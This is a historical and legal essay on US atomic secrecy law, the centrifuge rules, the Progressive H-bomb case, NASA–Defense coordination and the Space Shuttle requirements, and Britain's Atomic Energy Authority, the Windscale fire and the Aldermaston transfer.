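Restricted Data also had its own clearance system. Under the 1946 Act, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to look into the character, associations and loyalty of each contractor employee. The Commission then decided whether that person could safely see the data. After the quarrels of 1947, the Commission agreed to accept the armed forces' own clearances for military personnel if those clearances met its standards.

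In 1954 Congress wrote a similar bargain into law. The Commission may authorise its employees and contractors to share data with an officer if the head of the officer's agency, or a deputy, certifies that the officer needs it for his duties and determines, under the agency's own procedures, that sharing it with him is safe. The Secretary of Defense must also find that those procedures are adequate and reasonably close to the Commission's standards.

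The armed forces thus investigate their own people, but against a civilian standard. The word "may" also means that Congress did not require the Commission to share data with every officer who passed. Even if the defence side established that an officer was trustworthy and needed the information, the officer could still be denied it.

### The centrifuge rules

As long as the government owned nearly all atomic research, it hardly mattered whether a private person could create Restricted Data. The few companies that worked with such data in the 1950s had accepted the Commission's secrecy rules by contract. The Attorney General had considered the question in 1947 and thought Congress probably meant to cover private work. He admitted that this view was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested that Congress might remove the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin". The Commission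 passed his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, which did not act on it.

The gas centrifuge made the question urgent because a centrifuge plant might be small, cheap and easy to hide. A gas centrifuge is a rapidly spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the slightly heavier and far more common uranium-238. According to Time's *Atoms at Retail*, wartime scientists had set it aside in favour of an enormous plant in Tennessee that pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers.

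The technology was also already abroad. Gernot Zippe, who had built a centrifuge in the Soviet Union, worked on it for the Commission from 1958. He then returned to Germany and joined a company that was making centrifuges experimentally. A declassified Commission paper, released by the National Security Archive (2022), rated the German programme as the most extensive and complete in the world.

The Germans were working on gas centrifuges in the open. The Commission's director of classification worried that China might one day simply buy centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*. The Commission's experts estimated that a country like Israel or Brazil could use centrifuges to reach the point of making nuclear weapons in about six and a half years, and that Cuba or Egypt could do so in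 about eight with help from a more industrial country. American officials sought an agreement on secrecy with the British, Germans and Dutch. Such an understanding has been in effect since 1960, according to William Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*.

Several American companies began exploring centrifuge research in the same year. The Commission's staff first proposed giving companies permits to see the government's centrifuge secrets. In return, a company would hand over its technical data and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff then noticed that a company with no interest in the government's secrets would not need a permit and would escape the rules. The Commission closed this gap in April 1961 by applying the terms "irrespective of whether access" to its secrets was desired. It was now treating a company's own research as Restricted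 Data, although it avoided saying so plainly.

By 1964 the staff was ready to take an explicit position, and it drafted a new regulation on the basis that Restricted Data included information from people who had never worked on any government atomic project. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, replied in 1965 that his department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered private data or authorised such a regulation. One of the Commission's own lawyers conceded informally that there was "substantial merit" in Barrett's arguments. Justice officials eventually agreed that the regulation would be acceptable if the Commission removed its specific references to criminal penalties, which suggests they were not fully confident in it.

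The Commission published a draft regulation in 1967. The atomic energy committee of New York City's bar association objected that Congress had never clearly considered private data in 1946 or 1954, because important private research had not yet begun. After more redrafting, the commissioners put the regulation off again in January 1969 and never issued it. They went back to "no-fund contracts", in which a company received no government money but agreed to the secrecy rules. These contracts avoided much of the legal argument but depended on the company's willingness to sign.

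But the government did not give up the broader claim. In 2001 the Department of Energy decided that SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers, contained privately generated Restricted Data, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons and government secrecy.

### United States v. The Progressive

The courts came close to ruling on born secrecy only once. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government did not argue that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them. Morland and his editor thought that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of a debate they had a right to join.

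The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It was one of the few injunctions in American history to prevent the publication of a story, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country needs a large industrial base and many skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he concluded that it contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he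 could not find in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the design ideas were not in the public literature. Warren thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that would not work. As an example of such wasted time, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, an error that nobody noticed for about a year.

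American courts start with a heavy presumption against stopping publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute applied. In the magazine's case, Congress had authorised injunctions against disclosing Restricted Data. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

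That comparison is persuasive, but a judge could use it to suppress almost anything that slightly increased the chance of a catastrophe. Warren did not try to estimate how much this article increased it. For anyone to die, a foreign government would have had to read the article, build an industry, make a bomb and use it. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice William Brennan had wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster of that kind.

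Warren had hoped to avoid the decision. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered the parties a panel of mediators made up of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. He said he would issue the injunction that afternoon if either side declined, and he did. In July the Supreme Court refused to order a faster appeal.

In August, while the case was still in court, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing substantially the same information. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. The *Madison Press Connection* published the letter the next day, and on 17 September the Justice Department gave up trying to block publication.

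In a September 1980 settlement, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone under the Atomic Energy Act and released about 95 per cent of the secret court papers. The magazine and its co-defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

The lawsuit probably did some of the damage it was meant to prevent. To win the injunction, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore that the article correctly described the basic principles of the weapon. Scientists at two government laboratories complained that statements like this confirmed the secret, and the House Committee on Government Operations thought Brown's affidavit itself apparently should have been classified.

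No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and Warren never reached a final judgment, so the case settled very little about free speech. It remains unclear whether the government can stop people from publishing ideas they worked out themselves from public sources, and any attempt to classify private AI research would raise the same question. The Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data in some circumstances. Warren thought this included publishing it in a magazine, but the record of the congressional debates does not settle the point. He did not expressly discuss born secrecy, and he said the danger would have justified an injunction even without the statute.

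### Whether the secrecy has been worth it

The best argument for the regime is that it slows the spread of nuclear weapons. Warren noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs some 26 years after the United States first exploded one. In 1980 the Department of Energy told Congress that born secrecy was as vital in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War.

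The number is suggestive, but it cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the difficulty of getting fissionable material and building the factories. The journalist William Sweet observed in 1979 that successive countries had tended to take less time to get from their first atomic bomb to their first hydrogen bomb, except for France. This suggests that secrecy was becoming less effective. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on controlling nuclear materials and hardly at all on controlling information.

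Secrecy about centrifuges has a mixed record. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole the technology despite the understanding among the four governments, and it later spread to Iran and North Korea, as Burr notes. This was a serious failure, but Khan would have had little reason to steal designs that were publicly available, so secrecy had presumably kept some of the technology from others until an insider got round it.

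Critics told Congress in 1957 that secrecy was holding back science, though neither they nor the Commission offered much data. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, said that only a favoured few could learn about the problems of current reactors, so only they were likely to solve them. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified that outsiders could not be sure what the Commission had declassified and did not dare publish an original thought. The Commission held that much atomic research was unclassified from the start, because new work on a subject it had already opened was not born secret. Parsegian said that classified reactor work had produced relatively few patentable ideas, but he partly blamed the special patent rules.

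Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

Over-classification is almost built into the design, because officials can keep something secret by doing nothing. In drafting the 1954 Act, the House considered a clause that would have ended the secrecy of most data after three years unless officials specifically found that it was still necessary, but Congress left it out. In one example from the *Progressive* affair, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government itself had released secrets in the case. Officials classified their letter and kept it classified even after national publications had printed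 it in full. They released it the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980.

The constitutional objection is probably the most serious, and the government's own lawyers partly shared it in the 1960s. Floyd Abrams, a leading press lawyer, told Congress in 1980 that the government should have to prove that a publication would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He thought it "constitutionally unacceptable" to require only proof that the material belonged to a forbidden category.

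Department of Energy officials insisted at the same hearings that the law had worked, because a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the information had come out anyway and nobody had been convicted. He asked whether the threat of the law was more useful to the department than the law itself, and its deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, said this "may very well be true". The department's witnesses also acknowledged that no statute barred a private citizen from merely possessing Restricted Data. They also could not require a writer who had never had access to government secrets to submit an article for review. They were able to act against Morland before publication because his magazine had sent them a copy.

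## NASA and the Department of Defense

In July 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, President Eisenhower signed the law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Congress had to divide space work between civilians and the armed forces, as it had divided atomic energy work when it created the Atomic Energy Commission twelve years earlier. It reused two arrangements from atomic energy, a liaison committee and an appeal to the President. But it let NASA and the Department of Defense each have a space programme, whereas the Commission had held a monopoly that included making the bombs.

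### How the Space Act divided the field

In early February 1958, Eisenhower still thought the Department of Defense should run all the country's space programmes, because the military ones mattered most and a second organisation would duplicate their work, according to Day's *Invitation to Struggle*. His science adviser, James Killian, doubted that a military programme would represent the interests of civilian scientists. Vice President Nixon argued that a separate civilian programme would do more for the country's standing abroad. A month later, Eisenhower decided to build a civilian agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body that had long worked with the Air Force.

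The defence side also stood to benefit from a peaceful-looking programme. In 1955 a government panel under Killian had proposed launching a small scientific satellite first, to establish that international law allowed satellites to pass over other countries. Spy satellites could then rely on that precedent.

Section 102(b) of the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (NASA, 1958) gave a civilian agency control of the space activities that the United States sponsored, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons systems, military operations or the country's defence. The Department of Defense would direct the exceptions, including the research and development needed for defence. The President would decide which agency was responsible for any particular activity.

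The word "primarily" favoured the civilian side, since a satellite equally useful to civilians and the military would go to NASA by default. But the exception for defence research was broad, and the Department of Defense could plausibly claim most kinds of rocket under it. Day calls the line "purposely blurry". Eilene Galloway, who advised the Senate on the bill, recalled in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) that Eisenhower's draft had been even less clear. Senator Richard Russell rewrote it to separate the two agencies' responsibilities and let the President decide doubtful cases.

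Congress also required the President to assign responsibility for major space activities, specify which ones both agencies could pursue at once, and resolve their differences, including over whether a project counted as a space activity. A National Aeronautics and Space Council would advise him. The Senate had wanted a powerful policy board, which the White House thought would usurp the President's authority. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, broke the deadlock by suggesting that the President chair the board. Eisenhower saw little value in the Council, which met only eight times before he stopped convening it in January 1960.

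The Act did not mention astronauts, so the largest early question was who would put people into space. The Air Force had a $106.6 million plan, Man-in-Space-Soonest, to orbit a man by June 1960. According to *Birth of NASA*, a chapter on the origins of the first American crewed flights, Air Force officers presented the plan in late July 1958 to Roy Johnson, the head of a new Pentagon agency that controlled military space projects. Johnson refused to approve it, explaining that Eisenhower and his advisers saw no valid role for the military in human spaceflight. In August, Eisenhower formally gave the job to NASA.

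The Act also gave the president four years to transfer space functions, including whole organisations, from other agencies to NASA. Under Eisenhower, the Army gave up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in December 1958 and Wernher von Braun's rocket team in 1960. That left the Air Force as NASA's main military partner and rival.

### The Civilian-Military Liaison Committee

Congress added the Civilian-Military Liaison Committee to Eisenhower's bill because legislators worried that the civilian and military space programmes would keep useful discoveries from each other. The President appointed the chairman, who could be a serving officer. The Secretary of Defense chose at least one member to represent the department as a whole and at least one each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The NASA Administrator chose an equal number.

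Through this committee the two agencies had to "advise and consult with each other" on all space matters within their jurisdictions and keep each other "fully and currently informed". On paper this was fairer to the civilians than the Military Liaison Committee of 1946, because they had as many representatives as the defence side and either side could appeal:

1. The Secretary of Defense or the NASA Administrator concludes that something the other side has requested, done, proposed or failed to do is adverse to his own agency's responsibilities.
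2. The two men try to reach an agreement.
3. If they fail, either may refer the matter to the President, whose decision is final.

The committee had no part in this procedure. Its members could not lodge an appeal, and Congress gave them no power to settle a dispute. According to *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson, 2005), the charter of October 1958 also barred them from studying a disagreement or recommending a solution unless the Administrator or the Secretary asked them to.

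The committee's members soon began skipping meetings. In January 1959, two of NASA's four members sent lower-ranking alternates, and the Secretary of Defense's office sent nobody. The only item on the March agenda was a NASA presentation on launch vehicles. William Holaday, the chairman and only full-time member, told Congress in April that the committee was not contributing much. In July he complained that NASA and the Pentagon were making decisions without telling him, and by August he was describing the committee's work as the "exchange of mail". The committee met for the thirteenth and last time in December 1959, and Holaday resigned the following April.

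Holaday blamed the committee's membership, telling Congress that members who answered to superiors in their own agencies could not make firm decisions. Donald Carpenter had seen the same danger in the atomic energy committee. NASA and the Department of Defense never gave their representatives authority to decide, and the statute, which said only "advise and consult," did not require them to.

The committee also failed at the simpler job of passing on information. In December 1958 Air Force representatives discussed their upper stages (the parts of a rocket that take over after the lower part has burnt out) with NASA, but did not mention the Agena B, which the Air Force was considering for reconnaissance satellites. NASA went ahead with its own upper stage, the Vega, which had much the same performance, and signed contracts for it in March and May 1959. The Air Force authorised development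 of the Agena B that spring, again without telling NASA.

NASA gradually found out about the Agena B and cancelled the Vega in December. The duplication had cost about $16 million, and government auditors put most of the blame on the Air Force. One account that Erickson cites attributes the Air Force's silence to "national security". The Space Act contained no exception for secret projects, so the Air Force had a legal duty to tell NASA about the Agena B, but NASA could not appeal against an omission it did not know about. By the time NASA's first Administrator, T. Keith Glennan, took the matter to President Eisenhower, cancelling the Agena would have saved very little. According to an adviser's diary, Eisenhower was "obviously very angry".

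### Informal contacts and the Coordinating Board

Most day-to-day coordination took place between people working on the same projects. Many of NASA's space scientists had come from Army, Navy or Air Force research programmes in 1958 and still knew their former colleagues. Homer Newell, a senior NASA scientist, recalled in a history reproduced by American Spacecraft that the liaison committee was too removed from daily work to be as effective as these contacts. In May 1959 he and Pentagon officials agreed to set up a joint space science committee, with five members from each side, that would meet monthly to exchange information.

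The Air Force also lent NASA officers with experience in managing large missile projects. Early in 1960 NASA asked for the whole five-man team managing the Centaur, another upper stage, and a senior Air Force planner recommended resisting. General Thomas White, the Air Force's chief of staff, overruled him in a memo ordering the staff to supply key people even at some risk to their own programmes. White wrote that NASA would inevitably be closely associated, "if not eventually combined", with the military. After the memo leaked, some members of Congress suspected a takeover. White told them he was only explaining why his officers should cooperate, and Erickson thinks there was probably no organised campaign to absorb NASA.

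Informal contacts were useful but unreliable, and they had not prevented NASA's Vega mistake. Glennan wanted a better arrangement, and in November 1959 he told Eisenhower that neither the liaison committee nor the Space Council had been particularly useful. Eisenhower asked Congress to abolish both. He also asked it to delete the clause defining the military's share of space activities, arguing that the Pentagon already had ample authority to defend the country in space. In June 1960 the House passed a version that replaced the committee with a board of senior officials. Lyndon Johnson, who hoped to become President, refused to let the Senate consider it and said the next President might want something different.

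NASA and the Department of Defense created the Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board anyway, by an agreement signed in September 1960. Its co-chairmen were NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, and the Pentagon's director of defence research and engineering, who supervised all the department's technical work. Dryden explained that they were senior enough to settle many problems between the agencies and carry out their decisions. Six panels handled the details. One covered launch vehicles, so that neither agency would again develop a rocket stage without knowing about the other's. Newell's science committee became another panel.

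The new board had a weaker legal basis than the committee, since no statute required it. It worked better because its leaders could give orders in their other jobs. However, they left major policy to their superiors. The historian John Logsdon, whom Erickson quotes, noticed that over the years each agency tended to use coordination to protect its own programmes.

The old committee remained in law until 1965, when President Johnson abolished it in a reorganisation plan and took over its functions. Under the current law, the agencies must consult "through the President", where the original Act said "through the Liaison Committee", according to the notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The present code restates both the duty to consult and the right of appeal, according to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014).

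### Who could publish measurements of the Earth

The Space Act required NASA to spread information about its work as widely as was practicable and appropriate. This led to conflict with the armed forces over geodesy, the science of measuring the Earth. Scientists wanted the exact positions of points on its surface to test new theories about how the crust moves. The armed forces needed the same positions, along with precise measurements of gravity, to aim long-range missiles. They wanted to keep the data secret so that potential enemies would have to spend money obtaining their own.

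NASA and the Department of Defense argued for years over publishing results, even while they were building a geodetic satellite together. American scientists had already joined international programmes on the understanding that everyone would publish. After hearings in the House and pressure from scientists on the President's science adviser, the two sides settled on separate programmes. NASA would publish its results, and the Department of Defense alone would decide what to release from its own work.

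This settlement was possible only because NASA and the Department of Defense ran separate programmes. Under the atomic energy rules, a single definition of Restricted Data applied to everyone, so each dispute about publication had to be decided in favour of one side. In space, each agency could follow its own policy, although the government might then pay for similar measurements twice.

Pressure for secrecy also came from within NASA, where some people wanted to classify launch dates, partly because the agency's early launches had gone badly and its schedules kept slipping. Newell objected that many university researchers had no security clearances, and that countries such as India and Japan would not welcome tracking stations that did secret work. NASA gave participants the dates they needed and asked them to be discreet.

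### What the Air Force asked of the Space Shuttle

The Air Force lost both of its own human spaceflight programmes in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled the Dyna-Soar spaceplane in 1963, and the Nixon administration cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed reconnaissance station, in 1969. The Air Force had never found a military job in orbit that justified the cost of sending people to do it, and it already had the Titan rocket for launching satellites.

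This put it in a strong position when NASA proposed the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft meant to reduce the cost of reaching orbit. A reusable vehicle is expensive to develop and saves money only if it flies often. NASA's early cost models showed that the Shuttle would pay for itself only if nearly every American payload, including military ones, flew on it. By early 1970 NASA's leaders had recognised that they would probably need the Pentagon's support to win White House approval. In February the two sides formed a joint committee, through which the Air Force gave NASA its requirements.

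| Feature | NASA's early plans | Air Force requirement | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bay | 14 by 45 feet, to be enlarged later | 15 by 60 feet from the start | A larger orbiter |
| Lift | About 50,000 pounds | 50,000 to 65,000 pounds | More capacity than NASA needed for space station modules |
| Cross-range | At most 230 miles with straight wings | 1,100 miles | Large delta (triangular) wings and more heat protection |

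The Air Force wanted the large bay because 71 of the 149 payloads it expected to fly between 1981 and 1990 would not fit in the smaller one. Those 71 would have had to stay on Titan rockets, which would have badly damaged the economic case for the Shuttle. The Air Force based its lift requirement on the largest satellite in its inventory, which was used for reconnaissance, with some allowance for growth.

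Cross-range is the distance that a returning spacecraft can glide to either side of its path. The Air Force wanted to launch reconnaissance satellites into orbits over the poles. A rocket cannot safely do this from Florida because it would fly over inhabited areas, so the Air Force launched southwards from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. If something went wrong soon after launch, the crew might have to land after a single orbit. By then the Earth's rotation would have carried California more than a thousand miles to the east. The Air Force wanted the Shuttle to be able to glide that far sideways to reach it, so that a highly classified satellite would not come down in the Soviet Union.

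The demand for greater cross-range probably burdened the design more than the other two demands did. Maxime Faget, a NASA engineer, had proposed a simple craft with short, straight wings. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, he acknowledged that greater cross-range would require more heat protection, which would add weight. NASA dropped his design and accepted the Air Force's requirements for the bay and the cross-range.

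### Who paid, and how the military left

NASA paid to develop the orbiter. The Department of Defense later agreed to pay only the additional cost of materials and services for its launches during the first six years. Members of Congress and journalists complained that NASA was giving the Air Force a special price to keep its support. But the Air Force was also paying for a second Shuttle launch site at Vandenberg. The pad there had already cost billions of dollars over two cancelled programmes and the Shuttle, and no rocket had been launched from it.

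Neither side was an easy partner. NASA managers often changed the shuttle's design and told the Air Force afterwards. NASA had planned on 60 flights a year, 20 of them from Vandenberg, and then decided that this would require a fifth orbiter, which it expected the Air Force to buy. Defence officials refused to accept that their own plans required a fifth orbiter.

The Department of Defense became more and more dependent on the Shuttle. In 1973 its research director had advised keeping ordinary rockets as a backup. A few years later the deputy secretary told NASA that he expected to launch essentially all military payloads on the Shuttle once it had proved itself. Hans Mark, who had run a NASA research centre and became under secretary of the Air Force in 1977, decided that key satellites no longer needed to be able to fly on ordinary rockets as well as the Shuttle. In 1981 President Reagan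 ordered all government payloads onto the Shuttle as soon as it was ready. Uniformed Air Force leaders objected, but engineers modified several national security satellites so that they could fly only on the Shuttle.

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, and NASA did not fly another until September 1988. Satellites designed to launch only on the Shuttle had to wait until then. The year before the accident, the Air Force had won approval to buy ten large expendable rockets to reduce its dependence on the Shuttle. After the accident it ordered more and moved most of its satellites onto them. It also mothballed the Vandenberg pad, from which no Shuttle ever flew. The last Shuttle mission devoted mainly to a military payload was in December 1992.

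### Distortion or the price of approval

On its own, the cross-range requirement suggests that the Air Force spoiled a civilian spacecraft and then abandoned it. NASA gave up a lighter design for a one-orbit polar mission that never flew, and every Shuttle flight for 30 years carried the extra wing and heat protection. The longer glide range did give pilots more chances to land, but NASA's designers had been willing to do without most of it.

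The payload bay is a much weaker example. NASA had always planned to enlarge it to the size the Air Force wanted, and needed a lift of about 50,000 pounds for its own space station modules. NASA's more stubborn opponent on size was the White House budget office, which kept asking for a smaller Shuttle. Budget director George Shultz ended the argument, according to a bookseller's summary of a history by T. A. Heppenheimer, by deciding that a vehicle meant to serve the whole nation should have the full capability that the Air Force demanded and NASA hoped for. The Air Force seems to have helped NASA get the larger bay it wanted.

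NASA accepted the Department of Defense's demands to get the programme approved, but one of them, the cross-range requirement, distorted the design. If NASA had refused it, it would have lost the polar reconnaissance missions, and perhaps the department's support and the whole programme. The support NASA got in return was less secure than it probably realised, because the department could still choose a different rocket after NASA had built wings that it could not easily change.

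The military also had reason to think it had made a bad deal. It bought fewer satellites in the 1970s while it waited for the Shuttle, and this raised its space spending in the 1980s. By the early 1980s, it faced launch costs of nearly $300 million a flight. Day points out that the civilian officials who made these decisions moved on, while the officers who had to carry them out stayed and rose to senior posts. He thinks the officers' resentment still affected relations between NASA and the Air Force in the 1990s.

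## Weapons work inside civilian atomic agencies in Britain and France

The American armed forces monitored a civilian agency through a liaison committee and could appeal to the President. In Britain and France, civilian atomic agencies also designed nuclear weapons, but the defence side of government dealt with them mainly as a customer. It specified what it wanted and paid for it, while the agencies kept the laboratories and the scientists. Britain used this arrangement from 1954 to 1973, and France still uses it.

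### The Atomic Energy Authority

After the war, the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces, ran Britain's atomic programme. In 1954 Parliament moved it to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body outside the civil service.

Hansard's *Atomic Energy Authority Bill* records that Sir David Eccles, presenting the bill to the House of Commons, said weapons had until then been nine-tenths of the programme and would remain its main task for the moment. But he wanted to prepare for the day when nuclear power mattered as much to the economy as the bomb did to defence. He said government departments were good at secret armaments work but had no such tradition in civilian industry. One MP had understood that the change would free civil research from weapons, but Eccles replied that the two could not be separated because concentrating on either would damage the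 other.

The heads of the Authority's three groups all sat on its board. Sir William Penney ran the Weapons Group, Sir Christopher Hinton the Industrial Group and Sir John Cockcroft the Research Group, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*. The Weapons Group's main site was the research establishment at Aldermaston in Berkshire.

The defence side set its requirements through the Minister of Supply. The Authority could not develop or produce any part of a weapon except under arrangements made with him, and he was responsible for providing the forces with complete weapons. The one exception was that the Authority could experiment on its own initiative with ideas that might lead to better nuclear explosives, so Penney's scientists could investigate a new design without waiting for an order.

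However, the Minister of Supply could not order as much as he liked. The Lord President of the Council, a senior member of the Cabinet, had to ensure that weapons and civil uses each got their proper share of attention. The government gave him the job because his own department had no use for atomic energy. He could direct the Authority to do anything after consulting it, but was supposed to leave the details alone unless overriding national interests were at stake. Parliament reserved seats on the board for people with experience of atomic energy, finance and organising workers, but none for the armed forces. It also created no appeal route, presumably because ministers who disagreed could go to the Cabinet.

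At first the money came mainly from annual grants that Parliament voted to the Lord President. One MP objected and wanted the Authority to borrow for its capital spending instead (Hansard, 1954). By the early 1970s the Ministry of Defence was ordering warheads from the Authority under contract and paying for them out of the defence budget.

Eccles admitted that MPs had previously been unable to find out what the programme cost. They would now receive an annual report, from which the Lord President could remove anything he thought should stay secret. In the House of Lords, Viscount Stansgate said he was still "rather confused" about how Parliament would provide and control the money (Hansard, 1954). In April 1954, MPs spent more than half of a day's debate on a proposed clause headed "Authority for producing thermo-nuclear bomb" (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Authority Bill*, 1954). The clause did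 not become law. In July the Cabinet secretly decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and it told Parliament the following February.

### The Windscale fire

At Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland, two reactors called piles made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium in finned aluminium cartridges. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the uranium, then up a chimney more than 400 feet high.

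The military timetable affected the piles before they started up. In 1950, engineers feared that the piles would produce too little plutonium. Workers therefore trimmed the cooling fins on the cartridges, because the aluminium in them absorbed some of the neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, says they did this on site to a pressing timetable (quoted in Lowry, 2017). The smaller fins absorbed fewer neutrons but also carried away less heat.

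The demand for hydrogen bomb material came several years after the trimming, though popular accounts sometimes connect the two. The government wanted tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in the new weapons, and wanted to finish its tests before an international ban. The Authority put cartridges of lithium and magnesium into Pile No. 1 rather than wait for a purpose-built reactor. Lithium produces tritium by absorbing neutrons that could otherwise keep the chain reaction going, so the pile also needed slightly enriched uranium. Magnesium burns readily, so it was a fire risk in a hot, air-cooled reactor that engineers had designed only to make plutonium.

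The designers had also not known enough about graphite. Neutrons knock its atoms out of place, which stores energy that can later escape suddenly as heat. Operators learned to release this "Wigner energy" deliberately by warming the pile from time to time. In October 1957 they began the eighth release, with too few instruments to monitor the whole core. They heated the pile a second time on 8 October and found it on fire two days later.

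Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, climbed to the top of the pile, looked through the inspection holes and judged that about 120 channels were on fire. Workers tried to push out the burning cartridges with steel rods, and carbon dioxide made little difference. Tuohy finally used water, knowing it might cause an explosion, and the fire went out after he also switched off the fans. Radioactive iodine had already escaped, and the Authority had to pay farmers for milk they could not sell, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

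The Authority appointed its own committee of inquiry on 15 October, with the approval of Harold Macmillan, the Prime Minister. The committee was hardly independent. Penney chaired it, and his Weapons Group was the customer for Windscale's plutonium. The other members Macmillan named, according to Hansard (1957), were the deputy director of the Authority's research establishment at Harwell and two professors from its panel of engineering consultants.

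The committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in little more than a week, according to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too rapidly. This most probably burst one or more uranium cartridges, and the exposed uranium then oxidised and gave off more heat. But Penney could not entirely rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first. Arnold reviewed the records three decades later and found the precise cause still unclear. The tritium work may therefore have started the fire, but neither Penney nor Arnold established that it did.

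Military demand explains the thin safety margins better than it explains the ignition. The deadlines led to flammable cartridges being used in an unsuitable reactor, and probably made managers reluctant to shut it down long enough to install better instruments. But Wigner energy would have been dangerous even in a pile making plutonium slowly. David Mosey, who spent 30 years in the Canadian nuclear industry, criticised a problem that was much easier to fix, which was that the person in charge of the heating had no formal written guidance beyond a memo of fewer than 100 words.

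The haste predated civilian management, since the Ministry of Supply was still in charge when workers trimmed the fins in 1950, but civilian management did little to restrain it. The man who designed the bombs sat on the same board as the man who ran the piles, and both worked for an Authority whose main task was weapons. A manager at Windscale who thought the tritium programme too risky would have had to persuade his superiors to miss a deadline set by Cabinet policy. After the fire, the government created a separate inspectorate to license and regulate nuclear plants.

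The Authority wanted the government to publish Penney's report in full. Macmillan thought it had been written with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", but kept it secret because he feared it would shake public confidence in the Authority and endanger a new nuclear agreement with the United States. Parliament received a White Paper with what he called a less technical version, according to Hansard (1957). In his introduction, Macmillan partly blamed faults of judgement by the operating staff. Arnold considered this unfair to people who had acted bravely in an accident she thought "had become inevitable". The full report came out about 30 years later.

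### Why the weapons work moved in 1973

In April 1971 the British government published a report by Derek Rayner, who recommended bringing all the buying and development of military equipment, including Aldermaston's work, into one organisation within the Ministry of Defence. Parliament passed the necessary law in March 1973, and about 5,700 employees were due to change employer.

In the House of Lords, Lord Gladwyn asked why the ministry needed to take over Aldermaston if it already decided what was made there. Lord Carrington, the Defence Secretary, replied, "I do not manage the group" (Hansard, 1972). He said he could not get value from a defence budget of some £3,000 million a year unless he managed every establishment that did research and production for the forces. About four-fifths of Aldermaston's work was on nuclear weapons, and his department was already paying for that work.

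The best-known opponent was Tony Benn, who had been the civilian minister responsible for the Authority until 1970. When the government announced the transfer, he complained that the Cabinet would hear about nuclear matters from one minister instead of two (Hansard, 1971). In the Commons in January 1973, he argued that a housing minister can read what journalists and professors think of his officials' advice, but secrecy deprives a minister dealing with nuclear weapons of any such check. Benn therefore wanted a second minister to have access to the technical briefing. He also thought that scientists with troubled consciences should be able to approach a minister who would not be using the weapons.

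Ian Gilmour, the defence minister who answered him, said that the whole Cabinet was responsible for nuclear policy whichever department ran the laboratory. According to Hansard (1973), he also pointed out that the Authority made only certain parts of the warheads. Ministry of Defence establishments assembled them, and the ministry already had custody of the finished weapons. He added that Benn's own 1970 policy paper had mentioned moving Aldermaston to the Ministry of Defence as one possibility.

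Gilmour had the stronger argument about control. Benn conceded that it would not have been his place as the civilian minister to take on responsibility for nuclear weapons, so he probably could not have offered much of a second opinion. But he was right that the transfer removed an independent place for scientists to take their worries. It also took the laboratory away from a minister who had a reason to find civilian work for it. Benn had encouraged Aldermaston to use its expertise in small mechanical components to make artificial limbs for children harmed by the drug thalidomide.

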